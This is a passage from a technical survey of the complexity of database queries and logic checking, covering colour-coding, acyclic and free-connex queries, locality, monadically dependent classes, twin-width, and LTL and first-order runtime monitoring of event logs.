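The first four conditions form a path, but x ≠ y connects its ends. With many inequalities, the problem becomes NP-complete in combined complexity. For example, a query can link variables in a chain of messages, with one variable per node of the graph, and require them all to differ. Satisfying this query means finding a path that visits every node exactly once, known as a Hamiltonian path. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that acyclic queries with inequalities are still FPT, whether the parameter is the query's length or its number of variables.

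Their algorithm extends colour-coding, a technique that Noga Alon, Raphael Yuster and Uri Zwick invented for finding paths. Suppose we look for eight different agents, each of whom exchanged messages with the next. The difficulty is to remember which agents a chain has already used. Colour-coding remembers only their colours:

1. Assign each agent one of eight colours at random. This is the hashing step, which maps 1,000 agents to eight values.
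2. For each agent and each set of colours, record whether some chain ends at that agent and uses exactly those colours, each once. Start with chains of one agent, and extend a chain only to an agent whose colour is not yet in the set.
3. Answer "yes" if a chain uses all eight colours. Its agents must be different, because they have different colours.

There are only 2⁸ = 256 sets of colours, so one round takes at most 256 × 100,000 = 25.6 million steps. A round never gives a false "yes", but it can miss a chain if two agents in the chain share a colour. A given chain of eight agents gets eight different colours with probability 8!/8⁸, or about 0.24%. After 1,920 rounds, the chance of missing it every time is about 1%. These rounds take about 50 seconds in total at a billion steps a second, whereas nested loops need 10²⁴ iterations.

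For a general acyclic query, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis add colours to the rows of Yannakakis's tables. Each row carries the colours of the variables further down the tree that the program still has to compare with variables elsewhere, and the program drops these colours after the comparison. Inequalities within one condition need no colours, since the program can delete the rows that violate them at the start. If the remaining inequalities involve k variables, a random colouring works with probability greater than e^(−k). A fixed list of 2^O(k)·log n colourings can replace the random ones, since for any k elements, at least one colouring in the list gives them all different colours. The running time is then 2^O(k log k)·n·log² n, with no k in the exponent of n.

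### Adding "less than"

Replacing "not equal" with "less than" makes evaluating acyclic queries W[1]-hard. One source of hardness is that x ≤ y and y ≤ x together force x to equal y, so comparisons can turn a path into a cyclic query. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis remove this source by merging all variables that the comparisons force to be equal before testing whether the query is acyclic. The problem remains W[1]-hard for queries that are acyclic after merging, even if every comparison is strict.

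In their reduction from clique, elements are integers, and each edge of the graph has its own stretch of the number line. One relation links a number near the start of a stretch to a number near its end. Suppose two distant parts of the query are each matched to an edge, with numbers s₁ and e₁ for the first and s₂ and e₂ for the second. The conditions s₁ < e₂ and s₂ < e₁ both hold only if the stretches overlap, so the two parts must be matched to the same edge. The query consists of separate paths, and these strict comparisons make the paths agree on an edge without requiring any two variables to be equal.

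The order of events in a log is a comparison of this kind. One or two conditions of the form Before(e, e′) cause no difficulty, as the approval rule shows, but a search for many events with a complicated pattern of time constraints can be hard even if the rest of the query is a path.

### Counting the answers

Counting the answers is easy for acyclic queries that return all their variables. During the upward pass, the program stores with each row the number of ways to complete it further down the tree. To compute this number, it adds the counts of the matching rows within each branch and multiplies the totals across branches. In the small log, the three rows remaining at the root each have a count of 1, so the query has three answers.

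The method can fail if the query hides some variables behind "some element", because the same answer may then arise in several ways. Let Apart(x, z) hold when x and z are different agents who exchanged no messages, and consider the query that returns all lists x₁, …, xₖ satisfying

∃z ( Apart(x₁, z) ∧ … ∧ Apart(xₖ, z) )

This query is acyclic, and it is easy to decide whether it has any answers. Its answers are the lists of k agents that together fail to reach someone. With 1,000 agents there are 1,000^k lists, so there are fewer than 1,000^k answers exactly when some k agents together reach everyone. Counting the answers therefore solves dominating set, which is W[2]-complete.

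*Lower Bounds for Conjunctive Query Evaluation* (Mengel, 2025) gives a sharper bound for each fixed k ≥ 2. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis states that no single constant c below 2 is enough to solve satisfiability with v variables in about c^v steps for every fixed clause length. If it holds, no algorithm can count the answers to this kind of query in N^(k−ε) steps for any ε > 0, where N is the number of rows. The proof packs several agents into each element, so a query with k conditions searches for a much larger dominating set.

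Mengel also describes which acyclic queries allow fast counting. An acyclic query is "free-connex" if it stays acyclic after adding one more condition that contains exactly the variables the query returns. A program can count the answers to a free-connex query in nearly linear time. If an acyclic query is not free-connex and each relation occurs only once, counting takes about N² steps or more under the same hypothesis. The query for pairs of agents with a common contact is not free-connex because its conditions Msg(x, z) and Msg(y, z) form a triangle with the added condition on x and y.

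### Exact exponents for single queries

Like W[1]-hardness, the classification theorems apply to infinite classes of queries, not to single ones. Fine-grained complexity handles single queries by assuming more specific conjectures, usually that the best known algorithm for some well-studied problem is close to optimal. Mengel acknowledges that these conjectures deserve less confidence than those behind NP-completeness.

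The conjunctive queries that can be answered in linear time are almost completely characterized. Under two hypotheses, a yes-or-no conjunctive query that uses each relation only once has a linear-time algorithm exactly when it is acyclic. The first hypothesis is that no algorithm finds a triangle in a graph in time nearly linear in the number of edges. The second is that no algorithm improves the exponent for finding hypercliques, such as k agents of whom every three had a conversation together. Both are needed because, as Johann Brault-Baron proved, every cyclic query contains either a ring or a hyperclique pattern. The restriction to using each relation once also matters, because a ring of ten conditions on Msg is cyclic but holds whenever two agents have exchanged messages.

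The triangle query can be decided in less time than N^(3/2), its maximum number of answers. Alon, Yuster and Zwick split the elements into those that occur in few rows and those that occur in many. For each element in few rows, a program tries all pairs of its neighbours. Few elements occur in many rows, so matrix multiplication can handle them all at once. If ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, the best threshold between few and many rows gives a total time of about N^(2ω/(ω+1)), or N^1.41 for the current value of ω. In practice there may be no gain, because the fastest known matrix multiplication algorithms have enormous constant factors.

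Mengel finds far fewer tools for proving lower bounds above linear time. The best general upper bound comes from a method called PANDA, which evaluates any conjunctive query in about N^s·log N steps plus the size of the output, where s is the submodular width. Abo Khamis and colleagues, whose tutorial is about PANDA, know of no query for which an algorithm without fast matrix multiplication does better.

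PANDA derives its plans from proofs about entropy, the average amount of information in a random choice. Take the query about files y and w again, and choose one of its answers at random, all equally likely. The entropy of the whole answer is then the logarithm of the number of answers, and the entropy of the pair (x, y) is at most log N, because Write has only N rows. Suppose also that each file has only one deleter and that no agent deleted more than C files. Given w, there is then no uncertainty about x, and given x, the uncertainty about w is at most log C. Standard inequalities combine these facts into

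2·log(number of answers) ≤ 3·log N + log C

so there are at most N^(3/2)·√C answers. With a million rows and C = 100, that is 10¹⁰, compared with 10¹² if one knows only the sizes of the relations. Each step of such a proof corresponds to an operation on tables, such as joining two of them or splitting one by how often its elements occur. The proof that an intermediate table stays small thus also provides the instructions for computing it.

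Nobody knows whether the submodular width is always the best possible exponent. Abo Khamis and colleagues cite a result by Karl Bringmann and Egor Gorbachev that, for relations with two columns, a submodular width below 2 is the optimal exponent for listing the answers, under standard conjectures. For conjunctive queries in general, the known lower bound matches the submodular width for some queries and is lower for others. Where they differ, nobody knows which of the two could be improved.

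For queries with few variable names, Nakamura and Uezato (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Dichotomy for Bounded-Variable Query Evaluation*, ask whether one can beat N^k, the counterpart of Vardi's bound for objects with N rows. The answer depends on k:

| Names | Time for first-order sentences |
|---|---|
| Any fixed number, one-place relations only | 2^O(q)·N |
| 2 | 2^O(q)·N |
| 3 | 2^O(q)·N^ω |
| k ≥ 4, with a relation of two or more columns | No general algorithm with exponent below k, under a conjecture |

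The conjecture is that no algorithm for satisfying as many three-part clauses as possible is substantially faster than trying all 2^v assignments to the v variables, even if the number of clauses is only proportional to v. The lower bound holds even for sentences built from "some" and "and" with a single two-place relation.

These hard sentences depend on reusing names. A sentence with k names states that there are k elements such that every group of k − 1 of them passes a test. Each test leaves one name free, which can be reused for a certificate that the group passes. This reuse is impossible if all quantifiers must stand at the front, and for k ≥ 3 an algorithm can then evaluate the sentence in slightly less than N^(k−1) steps. For each ε > 0, Nakamura and Uezato construct a fixed sentence that no algorithm evaluates in N^(k−ε) steps, if the conjecture holds. The sentence changes with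 ε, and it remains open whether a single sentence could rule out every exponent below k.

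## Restrictions on the object that remove the large exponent

Finding eight agents who all exchanged messages with one another becomes easy if every agent has few contacts, even though the query stays the same. If each of the 1,000 agents has at most ten contacts, a program can take each agent in turn and try the 120 ways to choose seven of its contacts. It then checks at most 120,000 groups instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁹. Limits on the shape of the object can remove the large exponent for every first-order sentence.

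### Counting neighbourhoods

Two elements are neighbours if they occur together in some row. The degree of an object is the largest number of neighbours any element has. In 1996, Detlef Seese proved that first-order checking takes linear time on objects of bounded degree. Siebertz and Vigny give the running time as f(d, q)·n, where d is the degree.

The proof works because first-order sentences are local. The r-neighbourhood of an element contains every element within r steps of it, together with the rows that connect these elements. Two r-neighbourhoods are of the same kind if they differ only in the names of their elements. For every sentence and every degree bound d, there are a radius r and a threshold t such that the truth of the sentence depends only on how many elements have each kind of r-neighbourhood, with all counts of t or more treated as equal. According to *Hanf Locality and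 Invariant Elementary Definability* (2025), William Hanf began the study of locality in 1965, and Fagin, Larry Stockmeyer and Vardi proved the threshold version for bounded degree.

The argument for this follows the elements that the quantifiers pick one after another. If a new element is close to an earlier one and r is large enough, the neighbourhood of the earlier one already describes it. If it is far from all earlier ones, only its own neighbourhood matters. The remaining question is whether an element of the required kind exists far from the earlier choices. When the degree is bounded, only a limited number of elements are close to those choices, so if enough elements are of the required kind, at least one of them is far away.

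For example, a sentence with a radius of 100 can't distinguish a ring of 1,000 agents from two separate rings of 500, although only the single ring is connected. In both objects, the 100-neighbourhood of every agent is a chain of 201 agents, so both have 1,000 neighbourhoods of the same kind.

Bounded degree also limits the number of kinds. If the degree is 3, a 2-neighbourhood has at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 elements. Ten elements form 45 pairs, so for the relation Msg there are fewer than 2⁴⁶ kinds, however large the object is. The algorithm then takes four steps:

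1. Compute r and t from the sentence and the degree.
2. Explore the r-neighbourhood of each element, which takes a number of steps that does not depend on n.
3. Add 1 to the counter for that kind of neighbourhood, unless the counter has reached t.
4. Determine from the counters whether the sentence is true.

For example, if no agent has more than two contacts, there are four kinds of 1-neighbourhood: the agent has no contacts, one contact, two contacts who exchanged messages with each other, or two who did not. The query for three agents who all exchanged messages with one another is true exactly when the counter for the third kind is above zero.

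For the last step, a program can't always find an object for each combination of counters and check the sentence there. It can't always tell whether such an object exists, because satisfiability is undecidable even for graphs of bounded degree. *An optimal construction of Hanf sentences* (2011) avoids the search by translating the sentence directly into conditions on the counters. The translation takes triply exponential time, roughly 2^(2^(2^q)), and a matching lower bound shows that the translated sentence sometimes has to be this long.

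### Objects with hubs

A bound on the degree excludes many simple objects. If 999 agents write only to one coordinator, the coordinator has degree 999. In the invented log, the average agent has 100 contacts and carries out 200 events.

Martin Grohe, Stephan Kreutzer and Sebastian Siebertz extended the result to nowhere dense classes of graphs, which allow such hubs. Given a radius r and any graph in a class, one can merge separate connected groups of nodes, each within r steps of a centre, into single nodes, and then delete any nodes and edges. The class is nowhere dense if, for each r, there is a limit on the size of the cliques that this can produce. Classes of bounded degree are nowhere dense because a group of limited radius has a limited number of neighbours. Planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, are nowhere dense because they remain planar after merging and never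 contain a clique of five.

The algorithm follows a game between two players. In each round, the first player picks a node and restricts the game to its r-neighbourhood, and the second player, called Splitter, deletes one node from it. Splitter wins when nothing is left. On graphs from a nowhere dense class, Splitter can win within a number of rounds that depends on r and the class, but not on the size of the graph. With the coordinator and 999 agents, for instance, Splitter deletes the coordinator first. No edges remain, so the next neighbourhood is a single agent, which Splitter deletes to win in the second round.

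The algorithm uses locality to reduce the sentence to questions about neighbourhoods. In each neighbourhood it deletes the node that Splitter would delete, colours that node's former neighbours so that no information is lost, and repeats the process. The recursion ends after a bounded number of rounds, and the running time is f(q)·n^(1+o(1)), which is almost linear in n.

For classes closed under deleting nodes and edges, nowhere dense classes are the limit if FPT differs from AW[*]. If such a class is not nowhere dense, it contains a stretched copy of every graph, in which a path of some fixed length replaces each edge. A formula can state that such a path joins x and y. If every original node has at least three neighbours, which is easy to arrange, the formula can also recognise the original nodes, because nodes inside the paths have exactly two. Any sentence about an arbitrary graph can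 therefore be translated into a sentence about its stretched copy that is longer by only a constant factor.

If the object's graph has bounded treewidth, Courcelle's theorem gives linear time even for monadic second-order logic. *Algorithmic Meta-Theorems* (2009) explains that the proof encodes the object as a labelled tree.

### Classes that cannot encode every graph

The class of all cliques is not nowhere dense, yet checking a sentence on a clique is trivial because all its nodes are alike. The argument about stretched copies does not apply, since it requires deleting edges and a clique with edges removed is not a clique. Researchers therefore turned to hereditary classes, which are closed under deleting nodes but not necessarily under deleting edges.

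For hereditary classes, the boundary is monadic dependence. A hereditary class is monadically independent if there is a single formula φ(x, y) that, for every graph H, encodes H in some graph G of the class. The formula encodes H in G if some of the nodes of G form a copy of H after the edges of G are replaced by edges joining x and y whenever φ(x, y) or φ(y, x) holds. The class is monadically dependent if no such formula exists.

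The class of all possible logs is independent even if no agent ever sends a message. Any graph H can be encoded as a log with an agent for each node and a file for each edge, where the two agents at the ends of an edge read its file. The formula "x and y read a common file" then defines the edges of H. A class of logs can be dependent only if some rule or habit prevents such arbitrary patterns. Logs like the one with seven teams, where agents wrote to everyone outside their own team, form a dependent class.

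In 2024, Jan Dreier, Nikolas Mählmann and Szymon Toruńczyk proved that first-order checking is AW[*]-hard on every hereditary class that is monadically independent. The conjecture that it is FPT on all other hereditary classes was still open in July 2026, when *Neighborhood Complexity and Radius-1 Merge-Width in Monadically Dependent Graph Classes* (Dreier, Mählmann and colleagues) called it the central open problem in the area.

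Later that year, Dreier, Mählmann and Toruńczyk (2026) announced a proof in *First-Order Model Checking on Monadically Dependent Graph Classes*. Their algorithm takes time proportional to n^(3+ε) for every ε > 0, where n is the number of nodes. Together with the hardness result, this determines exactly which hereditary graph classes are tractable, assuming that FPT differs from AW[*]. The theorem also covers objects with several two-column relations, such as the invented log. The factor in front of n^(3+ε) depends on the class, the sentence and ε, and it need not be a computable function of the sentence, so the result gives a slightly weaker form of FPT than usual.

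The work is a preprint, but its authors report that they formalised all its results in Lean, a system that checks each step of a proof by computer. They also say that OpenAI's model GPT-6 found a gap in their draft and later made the observation they used to close it.

### How the proof works

The proof uses construction sequences, a way of building graphs that Dreier and Toruńczyk (2025) introduced in *Merge-width and First-Order Model Checking*. At the start, each node is its own part and every pair of nodes is unresolved. Each step either merges two parts or resolves them. Resolving two parts means declaring all unresolved pairs between them to be edges, or all of them to be non-edges. The sequence ends with one part and no unresolved pairs. Its radius-r width is the largest number of parts that any node can reach, at any moment, along at most r resolved pairs.

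For the log with seven teams, a construction sequence first merges each team into one part. It then resolves all pairs between different teams as edges, merges the seven parts, and resolves the remaining pairs as non-edges. No agent ever reaches more than seven parts. For a graph of degree 3, the sequence can resolve every edge first, then merge all the nodes and resolve the remaining pairs as non-edges. For r = 2, a node reaches at most ten nodes, including itself, so it reaches at most ten parts.

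The sequences come from a companion paper, *Monadically Dependent Graph Classes Have Almost Bounded Merge-Width* (Dreier, Mählmann and colleagues, 2026), which proved that every graph in a monadically dependent class has a construction sequence whose width grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. A program can find this sequence in roughly n³ steps. The method puts two nodes in the same part if they have the same neighbours in a set of reference nodes. This set starts with all nodes, so every part is a single node, and shrinks until it is empty and only one part remains. Each round at least halves the number of nodes still to be processed, so about log n rounds suffice.

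This requires the number of parts to stay small. In an arbitrary graph, nodes can connect to s reference nodes in 2^s different ways, or about a million for s = 20. The July paper had proved that in a monadically dependent class the number of ways is only s^(1+o(1)), which is almost linear in s.

The model-checking algorithm then goes through the construction sequence and records each node's type, the set of formulas up to a given quantifier rank that hold for the node and its surroundings. Earlier algorithms of this kind allowed for every possible type, and the number of these is a tower of exponentials in the width. That is acceptable if the width is constant, but not if it grows with n, however slowly.

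Dreier and colleagues instead store only the types that occur. They prove that in a monadically dependent class, formulas that may name any node in a set U distinguish at most |U|^d types, where d depends on the class and the quantifier rank, but not on U. After a merge, the algorithm only has to rename the parts that the types mention. After a resolve step, nodes that were far apart may become close, so the algorithm assembles their new types from the old ones. There are about n steps, and each takes about n² time. At the end, every pair of nodes is resolved, so any node's surroundings include the whole graph, and the node's type determines whether the sentence is true.

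The algorithm has a setting whose best value depends on the class, which the algorithm is not given. It therefore runs with every possible value at once, gives the j-th a 2^(−j) share of the computing time, and returns the first answer.

On the invented log, n³ steps take half a year at a billion steps a second, the same time as three nested loops over all its elements. The approval sentence has three quantifiers, so the theorem would offer no advantage for it even if the hidden factor were 1. The theorem can help only with sentences that have more quantifiers.

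### The factor that depends on the sentence

All these running times contain a factor f(q), which can be enormous. The numbers 2, 2², 2^(2²) and so on are called towers of height 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first four towers are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth has 19,729 digits. Markus Frick and Martin Grohe proved in 2004 that, if FPT differs from AW[*], no algorithm checks first-order sentences on trees in time f(q)·n^c with f bounded by a tower of fixed height with q as the top exponent. They proved the same for strings. *Model Checking Lower Bounds for Simple Graphs* (Lampis, 2013) extended the result to threshold graphs, which are built by adding nodes one at a time and joining each new node to all earlier nodes or to none.

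For trees, the proof represents numbers so that very short formulas can compare very large numbers. The number 0 is a single node. The tree for any other number has one branch for each 1 in its binary notation, and that branch is the tree for the position of the 1. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, with 1s at positions 0 and 2, so its tree has branches for 0 and 2. Trees of height 3 can represent the numbers up to 15, trees of height 4 those up to 65,535, and trees of height 5 those up to 2^65,536 − 1.

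Two trees represent the same number if every branch of either tree represents the same number as some branch of the other. A formula can express this with a fixed number of additional symbols for each level of the tree.

Any graph can be written as one large tree by numbering its nodes, then making a branch for each node and a branch for each edge that contains the numbers of its two ends. Any sentence about the graph can then be rewritten as a sentence about the tree, which uses comparisons of numbers to state that two nodes share an edge. The new sentence is only slightly longer, since height 5 is enough for any graph that could arise in practice. The height grows with n, but so slowly that if f stayed below a tower of fixed height, the extra length would multiply the running time by less than n. First-order checking on arbitrary graphs would then be FPT.

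The lower bound concerns how f grows as sentences get longer, so it does not exclude any particular value of f(10). For q = 10, a tower of height 10 is so large that nobody could write down even the number of its digits, but it is not the running time of a ten-symbol sentence. Such a sentence has room for at most three quantifiers whose variables occur in a condition, so nested loops can check it in at most about n³ rounds on any object.

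For sentences this short, the general methods can be slower than brute force. *First-order query evaluation on structures of bounded degree* (2011) gives a linear-time algorithm whose constant factor is triply exponential in the length of the query. If that constant were 2^(2^(2^10)), it would have more than 10³⁰⁷ digits, while n³ for the invented log has 17 digits. A good program might finish much sooner than its bound, but a linear-time theorem by itself does not show that a check is feasible.

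### What a time order does to a log

The relation Before connects every pair of events, so each of the 200,000 events in the invented log has at least 199,999 neighbours. This makes the log as dense as a clique, so the theorems about bounded degree and nowhere dense classes no longer apply.

An order on the events does not by itself cause the large exponent. If events carry only labels from a fixed list, such as "read" or "delete", the log is a string. As *On the Parameterized Intractability of Monadic Second-Order Logic* (2012) explains, a program can convert the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the string once. The conversion may take a very long time, but that time depends only on the specification.

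Checking becomes hard when events also refer to one another. Eickmeyer, van den Heuvel and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model-Checking on Ordered Structures* that first-order checking is AW[*]-hard on ordered objects even if each element links to at most one other, as when each response in a log refers to one request. Without the order, such an object has degree 1 and is very easy to check.

Their reduction turns each node of a graph into a block of consecutive events, with one event for each of the node's neighbours. Between two blocks it places two events that link to each other. For every edge of the graph, it links an event in one node's block to an event in the other's. A triangle becomes ten events:

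| Events | Role | Links |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | First node | 1 to 5, 2 to 9 |
| 3, 4 | Separator | 3 to 4 |
| 5, 6 | Second node | 5 to 1, 6 to 10 |
| 7, 8 | Separator | 7 to 8 |
| 9, 10 | Third node | 9 to 2, 10 to 6 |

Only separators link an event to the one directly after it, so a formula can use the order to identify where each block begins and ends. Two nodes share an edge exactly when some event in one block links to an event in the other.

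If a specification can refer only to the next event, not to all later ones, each element gains at most two neighbours. Eickmeyer and colleagues point out that Seese's theorem therefore still applies if the degree was already bounded. But agents who take part in many events have high degree, and with such agents the next-event relation is enough to encode any graph. For each edge between agents v and w, the log can contain three consecutive events, the first by v, the second by an agent who stands for no node, and the third by w. The formula "y acted two events after x" then recovers the graph.

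For ordered graphs, twin-width gives the exact boundary between easy and hard classes. Call two sets of nodes mixed if some but not all of the possible edges between them are present. A graph has twin-width at most d if one can merge its nodes step by step into a single part so that no part is ever mixed with more than d others. Bonnet, Giocanti and colleagues (2021), in *Twin-width IV*, and Simon and Toruńczyk (2021), in *Ordered graphs of bounded twin-width*, proved that first-order checking on a hereditary class of ordered graphs is FPT if the class has bounded twin-width and AW[*]-hard otherwise.

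Bonnet and colleagues also found an equivalent condition that is easier to apply. A hereditary class of ordered graphs has bounded twin-width exactly when, for some constant c, it contains at most cⁿ ordered graphs with n nodes. Otherwise, it contains at least (n/2)! of them for even n.

This separates two common kinds of log. In a program that does one thing at a time, function calls and returns nest like brackets. Each event opens a bracket, closes one or does neither, and these choices determine all the links. A log of n events therefore has at most 3ⁿ patterns of links, and checking is FPT. If a system sends many requests at once and the responses can arrive in any order, 100 requests followed by 100 responses can be linked in 100! ways, or about 10¹⁵⁸, compared with fewer than 10⁹⁶ for 200 nested events. Logs of this second kind are on the hard side of the boundary, although individual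 specifications, such as the approval rule, can still be easy to check on them.

The owner of a single log would want to know its twin-width. For an ordered graph of twin-width k, Bonnet and colleagues' FPT algorithm finds a sequence of merges of width at most 2^O(k⁴). Even if the hidden constant were 1, this bound would be 65,536 for k = 2 and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ for k = 3, which is far more than the number of events in the log.

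## Temporal formulas and text patterns checked on a single trace

If the events in a log carry only labels from a fixed list, an automaton can check any first-order sentence on the log, but building the automaton from the sentence may take far too long. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs, avoids this conversion. Its formulas describe how events follow one another in a trace, a finite sequence of recorded events.

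At each event, certain atomic statements hold, such as "delete" or "approve", and every formula is either true or false. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has four common operators:

| Formula | When it is true at event i |
|---|---|
| X A ("next A") | There is an event i + 1, and A is true there |
| F A ("eventually A") | A is true at event i or at some later event |
| G A ("always A") | A is true at event i and at every later event |
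| A U B ("A until B") | B is true at event i or some later event, and A is true at every event from i up to that one, not including it |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first event. F A is equivalent to "true U A" and G A to "not F not A", so a checker needs rules only for "next" and "until". Pnueli's traces were infinite. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) credits the version for finite traces to Giuseppe De Giacomo and Vardi. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues use that version for the plans of AI agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026).

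### Filling in a table from the last event

The condition "no deletion until an approval" is the formula ¬delete U approve. Bundala and Ouaknine (2013), in *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking*, give a rule for evaluating "until" from the event after it: A U B is true at event i if B is true there, or if A is true there and A U B is true at event i + 1. After the last event, it counts as false. A program can therefore fill in one row for each part of the formula, starting from the right:

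| | 1: read | 2: write | 3: approve | 4: delete | 5: write | 6: read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| delete | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| ¬delete | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| ¬delete U approve | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Event 6 is not an approval and nothing follows it, so the last row starts with "no". Event 5 is not a deletion, but it takes the "no" from event 6. Event 4 is a deletion, so its entry is also "no". Event 3 is an approval, which makes the formula true there, and events 2 and 1 keep the "yes". The trace therefore satisfies the formula.

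The "no" at events 5 and 6 shows that "until" requires an eventual approval. A trace with no deletions or approvals would therefore fail the check. Adding "or G ¬delete" makes the formula accept such traces.

The table has at most q rows and n columns, where n is now the number of events. Each cell takes a constant number of steps, so the evaluation takes about q·n steps. For the 200,000 events of the invented log, the four rows above have 800,000 cells, and a formula with 100 parts would need 20 million cells. Each part of an LTL formula depends on just one element, the current event, so its row has at most n entries. This is why checking LTL on a single trace is efficient in combined complexity as well as in data complexity.

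LTL is expressive even though it can be checked this quickly. A theorem Hans Kamp proved in 1968 implies that LTL, extended with past versions of its operators, can express every first-order condition on traces whose events carry only labels. But some of these conditions become enormously longer in LTL. If a program could translate every first-order sentence into LTL in time bounded by a tower of fixed height, one could check the sentence by translating it and filling in the table. This would contradict Frick and Grohe's lower bound for strings unless FPT equals AW[*].

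*Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (2012) proved that many processors can share the work efficiently, even though each cell may depend on the one to its right. Bundala and Ouaknine explain that a program can simplify an "until" before it knows both of its parts. For instance, A U B is true wherever B is true, whatever A is. They obtained the same parallel bound for metric temporal logic, which adds time limits such as "within an hour".

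This result depends on which connectives are allowed. If formulas may also use "either A or B but not both", checking a trace becomes PTIME-complete, which is strong evidence that it has no such parallel algorithm. Rewriting this connective with "and", "or" and "not" repeats both A and B, so nested uses can make the formula exponentially longer. An ordinary sequential program needs only one more rule for filling in a cell to handle the extra connective.

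### Every run of a finite-state system

Engineers who verify a design usually want to know whether all its possible runs satisfy a formula. They describe the design as a finite graph of states, with an arrow for each possible step. A run is an infinite path along the arrows, and n is now the size of the graph.

A table with one truth value per state no longer works. Suppose a state has two arrows, one leading to an approval and the other to a deletion, and nothing happens afterwards on either path. "Eventually approve" is true on one run and "eventually delete" on the other, but no run satisfies both. The program has to track which parts of the formula can be true together on the same run.

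Orna Lichtenstein and Pnueli showed in 1985 that a program can do this in time exponential in q but linear in n. The method searches for a run that violates the specification:

1. List the sets of subformulas that could all be true at one moment, with all other subformulas false. There are at most 2^q such sets.
2. Pair each state of the system with each set that agrees with the state's labels.
3. Draw an arrow from one pair to another if the system has the corresponding step and the two sets fit together. For example, if "next A" is in the first set, A must be in the second.
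4. Look for an infinite path that starts with the specification being false and on which every "A until B" in a set is followed by a B. In a finite graph, such a path must eventually stay within a group of pairs that can all reach one another, and a graph search finds these groups in linear time.

This takes 2^O(q)·n steps in total, so the problem is FPT in the length of the formula. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis took this bound as their model for database queries.

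*On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (2017) proves that LTL model checking remains PSPACE-complete in combined complexity even if the formula uses only one atomic statement. The proof uses a system whose runs can list any sequence of a machine's memory contents. The formula requires the list to start correctly, follow the machine's program and end in acceptance. To compare a memory cell with the same cell one step later, the formula repeats "next" once for every symbol in between, so the hardness comes from formulas whose length grows with the machine's memory. *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2008) cites Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke's 1985 result that the problem is only NP-complete for some choices of temporal operators.

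The bound is linear in the number of states, and a designer must be able to list those states. A program can have far more states than its text has characters.

### Formulas that refer to particular agents and files

The formula ¬delete U approve does not distinguish between files, so one approval of any file permits all later deletions. With 50,000 files, an engineer could write a separate formula for each file, using statements such as "approve file 88", but the specification would then be as long as a large part of the log.

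First-order temporal logic instead adds variables that range over identifiers. The approval rule becomes

G ∀f ( Delete(f) → O Approve(f) )

where O A ("once A") means that A is true now or was true at some earlier event. The same language can state that some k agents exist, each pair of which eventually exchanges a message:

∃x₁ … ∃xₖ ( F Msg(x₁, x₂) ∧ F Msg(x₁, x₃) ∧ … ∧ F Msg(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) )

A trace can encode any graph with one message per edge, in any order. The formula then expresses the clique query, so checking it is W[1]-hard and the number of agents is again in the exponent.

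Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, prove that checking one trace is PSPACE-complete in a logic of this kind. Their proof needs only a single event, which contains the elements 0 and 1, and it encodes quantified Boolean formulas in the same way as the proof for databases. Because there is only one event, the difficulty must come from the variables rather than from the order of events.

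### One table for each temporal subformula

A monitor is a program that reads a trace and reports whether a specification holds on it. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) describes a monitor that keeps a table for each temporal part of a first-order formula. The table has one column for each free variable of that part and lists the values that currently satisfy the part.

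For the approval rule, the only temporal part inside "always" is O Approve(f), and its table is a list of approved files. At each event, the monitor adds any newly approved file to the list. It then treats the list as an ordinary relation and runs a database query for files that are in Delete but not in the list. This is the same single pass over the log that solves the problem in about 200,000 steps, but it is derived automatically from the formula.

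Time limits require extra columns. If an approval expires after 24 hours, the table also stores the age of each approval, and the monitor deletes expired rows. A time limit on a future event delays the monitor's answer. In one example from Basin and colleagues, every input must appear as an output less than 6 time units later. An input arrives at time 6, and the events at times 7 and 9 do not contain the output. The monitor can report a violation only when it reads the timestamp of the next event, which is 13.

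With m identifiers, a table for s free variables can have m^s rows. Basin and colleagues prove that the size of their monitor's tables is bounded by a polynomial in the number of distinct values seen so far, whatever the length of the trace. The polynomial's degree is the largest number of columns in any table, including the extra columns for time. The result assumes finite relations and a fixed limit on how many successive events can have the same timestamp.

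The position of the temporal operators determines whether the exponent affects the monitor's memory or its running time. Suppose we want to know whether k agents have all exchanged messages with one another so far. If we write O in front of each condition Msg(xᵢ, xⱼ), each table has two columns and at most 100,000 rows for the invented log, but the monitor has to run a clique query on them.

Now suppose that each event contains all the messages of one day, and that a longer formula includes O ( Msg(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ Msg(x₆, x₇) ), with a condition for every pair of the seven variables. This part is true of seven agents who were all in contact with one another on the same earlier day. Its table has seven columns and would need more than 10¹⁵ rows if the log with seven teams recorded a single day.

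Some tables would even be infinite. For example, the part "x was once not on the list of staff" is true of every possible name that was ever missing from the list. If the whole formula concerns only people who approved something, the monitor can rewrite it so that this table contains only those people. Basin and colleagues also describe a version that represents infinite tables by automata. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a program based on the version for finite tables.

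### Answers before the trace is complete

A monitor that checks a growing trace may have to change its answer. The formula ¬delete U approve is false while the trace contains neither a deletion nor an approval, but it becomes true if the next event is an approval. If a deletion comes first, the formula stays false permanently.

Bauer and colleagues study monitors that give a verdict only when no continuation of the trace can change it, and otherwise report that the result is inconclusive. To decide whether a formula is already certain to fail, such a monitor must determine whether any continuation could satisfy it. This is about as hard as satisfiability, even after a single event, because "next A" is certain to fail exactly when no trace can satisfy A.

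| Problem | LTL | First-order temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Check one finite trace | About q·n steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Check all runs of a finite-state system | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |
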